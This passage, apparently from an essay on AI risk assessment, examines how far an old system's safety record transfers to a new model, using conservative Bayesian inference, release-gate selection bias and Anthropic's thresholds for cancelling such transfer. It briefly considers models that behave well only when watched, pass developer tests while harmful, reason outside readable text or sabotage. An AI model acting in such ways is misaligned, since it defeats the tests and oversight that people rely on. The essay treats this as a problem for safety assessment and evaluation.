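Engineers who assess safety-critical systems have a more formal way to give an old record partial credit, called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few people can justify a complete prior. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them gives after the evidence.

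Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They want to establish that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. In their example, the assessor holds three beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
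- There is an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is a 90% chance that the summer failure rate is no higher than the winter one.

The last belief is the "no worse than the existing system" condition. Medical regulation in the United States uses a similar idea, called "substantial equivalence", as does transport safety. The researchers support the 90% by noting that difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, but they don't derive it from those figures.

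They find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. If the assessor also has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raises their confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Further winter driving raises confidence less and less until it levels off.

These percentages look slightly too high. The following prior agrees with all three beliefs:

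| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |

A clean winter rules out the second row and makes the fourth less likely, but it doesn't lower the probability of the third, in which the car is perfect in winter and too dangerous in summer. After 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, this prior gives a confidence of 84.7%. The method should report the lowest figure that any permitted prior gives, so 89.9% can't be right. The exchange rate changes less. By the same calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones, so winter scenarios still count for much less than summer ones.

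With this prior, confidence peaks at about 86% after some 2,200 clean winter scenarios and then slowly falls. A very long run of clean winter scenarios gradually favours the third row, which predicts no winter failures, over the first, which predicts an occasional one. This is a warning for AI developers, because a model that behaves flawlessly only when it thinks people are watching would also have a perfect record in the old setting.

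An old system's safety record gives only limited assurance about a new system, because the new one may be worse. Suppose that, after seeing all the evidence, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system is safe enough and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The assessor can then be at least 89% sure that the new system is safe enough, since 99% + 90% − 100% = 89%. Certainty about the old system would raise this minimum only to 90%.

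### From a new season to a new model

In the self-driving example, the setting changes but the car and its software stay the same, whereas a new AI model is a change of system. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build on earlier work about replacing systems, including a 2020 paper by Littlewood, Salako and others on replacing software with a version people believe is better. The same mathematics applies if the old model takes the place of winter and the new model takes the place of summer. With the same beliefs and the published exchange rate, 1,000 failure-free tasks by the old model would count as much as about 120 by its successor.

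For AI models, the hardest belief to defend is that the new model is no worse than the old one. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was better aligned than any model it had released before, but rated its risk higher because it was more capable. A new model might therefore be no worse in how often it misbehaves but worse in how much harm results. An assessor has to say which of these the "no worse" condition refers to. On Anthropic's assessment, only the first could have held between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

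Much of the evidence that a new model is no worse also comes from the developer's tests. If a harmful model can pass those tests, the assessor's 90% estimate is too high, and more data about the old model will not correct it.

People usually give new models harder tasks and more freedom, so the setting changes along with the model. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the new model is no worse than the old one at the old tasks, and 90% sure that it is no worse at the new tasks than at the old ones. This guarantees only 80% confidence that both are true. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to extend their method to cases where the system and the setting change together, which would suit AI models much better.

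### Extending a trend in risk

An analyst who expects the next model to be more dangerous could try to estimate how much more by plotting the risk of past models against their capability and extending the line. If the plot includes only released models, the line will usually be too flat, because a release gate blocks a larger share of candidates as they become more dangerous.

Suppose the average risk of candidate models doubles with each generation, and half the candidates in each generation are three times as risky as the other half. Suppose also that the gate releases only models with a risk below 10%.

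| Generation | Risk of the safer half | Risk of the riskier half | Average, all candidates | Average, released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 16% | 48% | 32% | None released |

An exponential curve fitted to the released models rises by 41% per generation and predicts a risk of about 10% for the fourth generation, but the true average is 32%. An analyst who saw only the released models might expect about half of the fourth generation to pass the gate, although none would.

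Including the models that a release log lists as held back would reduce this error, but the analyst would have to estimate their outcomes from internal use or simulation. With data from only four or five generations, the result would still depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

The choice of capability measure can matter as much as the choice of models. Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index, but far ahead on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 4.5 percentage points below the earlier Mythos Preview on that test, so a line through the three models would fall and then rise steeply. If risk doubled with every six months of progress, a one-month lead would raise it by about 12%, and a six-month lead would double it.

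A smooth trend also leaves out sudden changes. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

### Changes that should cancel the transfer

At some point a new model differs so much from the old one that an assessor should stop relying on the old record at all. It is better to set that point before training the new model, when nobody has a product to defend yet. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) set conditions under which its analysis of Claude Opus 4 would extend to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

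The February 2026 report has a longer list of changes that could invalidate its conclusions unless Anthropic investigates further. Several correspond to steps in the argument from earlier models. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and fine-tuning means training an existing model further.

| Change | Anthropic's threshold | What it undermines |
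|---|---|---|
| More training | 5 times as many attempts in reinforcement learning, or gains equal to 5 times the computing power in initial training | Similarity to the last model |
| New fine-tuning | Almost any new version in broad use, except small patches using under 5% of the original fine-tuning computation | Similarity to the last model |
| Better reasoning | A gain equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace | The gate's ability to detect harmful goals |
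| Better sabotage | Less than half of Opus 4.6's failure rate on a test of sabotage ability | The gate's ability to detect harmful goals |
| Hidden reasoning | A competitive model that does far more of its reasoning outside readable text | The chance of noticing warning signs |
| Less oversight | Fewer than 25 technical staff able to see what the model does in a sensitive setting | The chance of noticing warning signs |

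Most new frontier models will probably cross at least one of these thresholds. That seems right, since partly repeating the tests costs much less than training a model. For new fine-tuning, Anthropic suggests such a partial repeat, and the model would still be covered if its results were similar or better. A large gain in reasoning ability deserves a stricter response, because the tests may no longer work. An assessor should then give the old record little or no credit and estimate the risk using evidence from the new model's own internal use, simulations and outside audits.

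Some changes outside the model, such as weaker safeguards or a looser gate, should also stop a safety record from carrying over. Discovering an old incident should prompt a review of earlier conclusions. After Anthropic found the January break-in, any argument that relied on Opus 4.6's clean record needed to be rechecked.

The threshold of a fivefold increase in training has a loophole. Anthropic measures the increase against the previous model that it has deployed to a significant extent and that its report covers. A model with four times the training would not cross the threshold, and it could become the baseline for the next model. After three such steps, training would have grown 64-fold without triggering a review on these grounds. If the models in between stayed inside the company, the public record would come from a model with a sixty-fourth of the newest model's training. Measuring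 each new model against the last one with a long public record would close the loophole.
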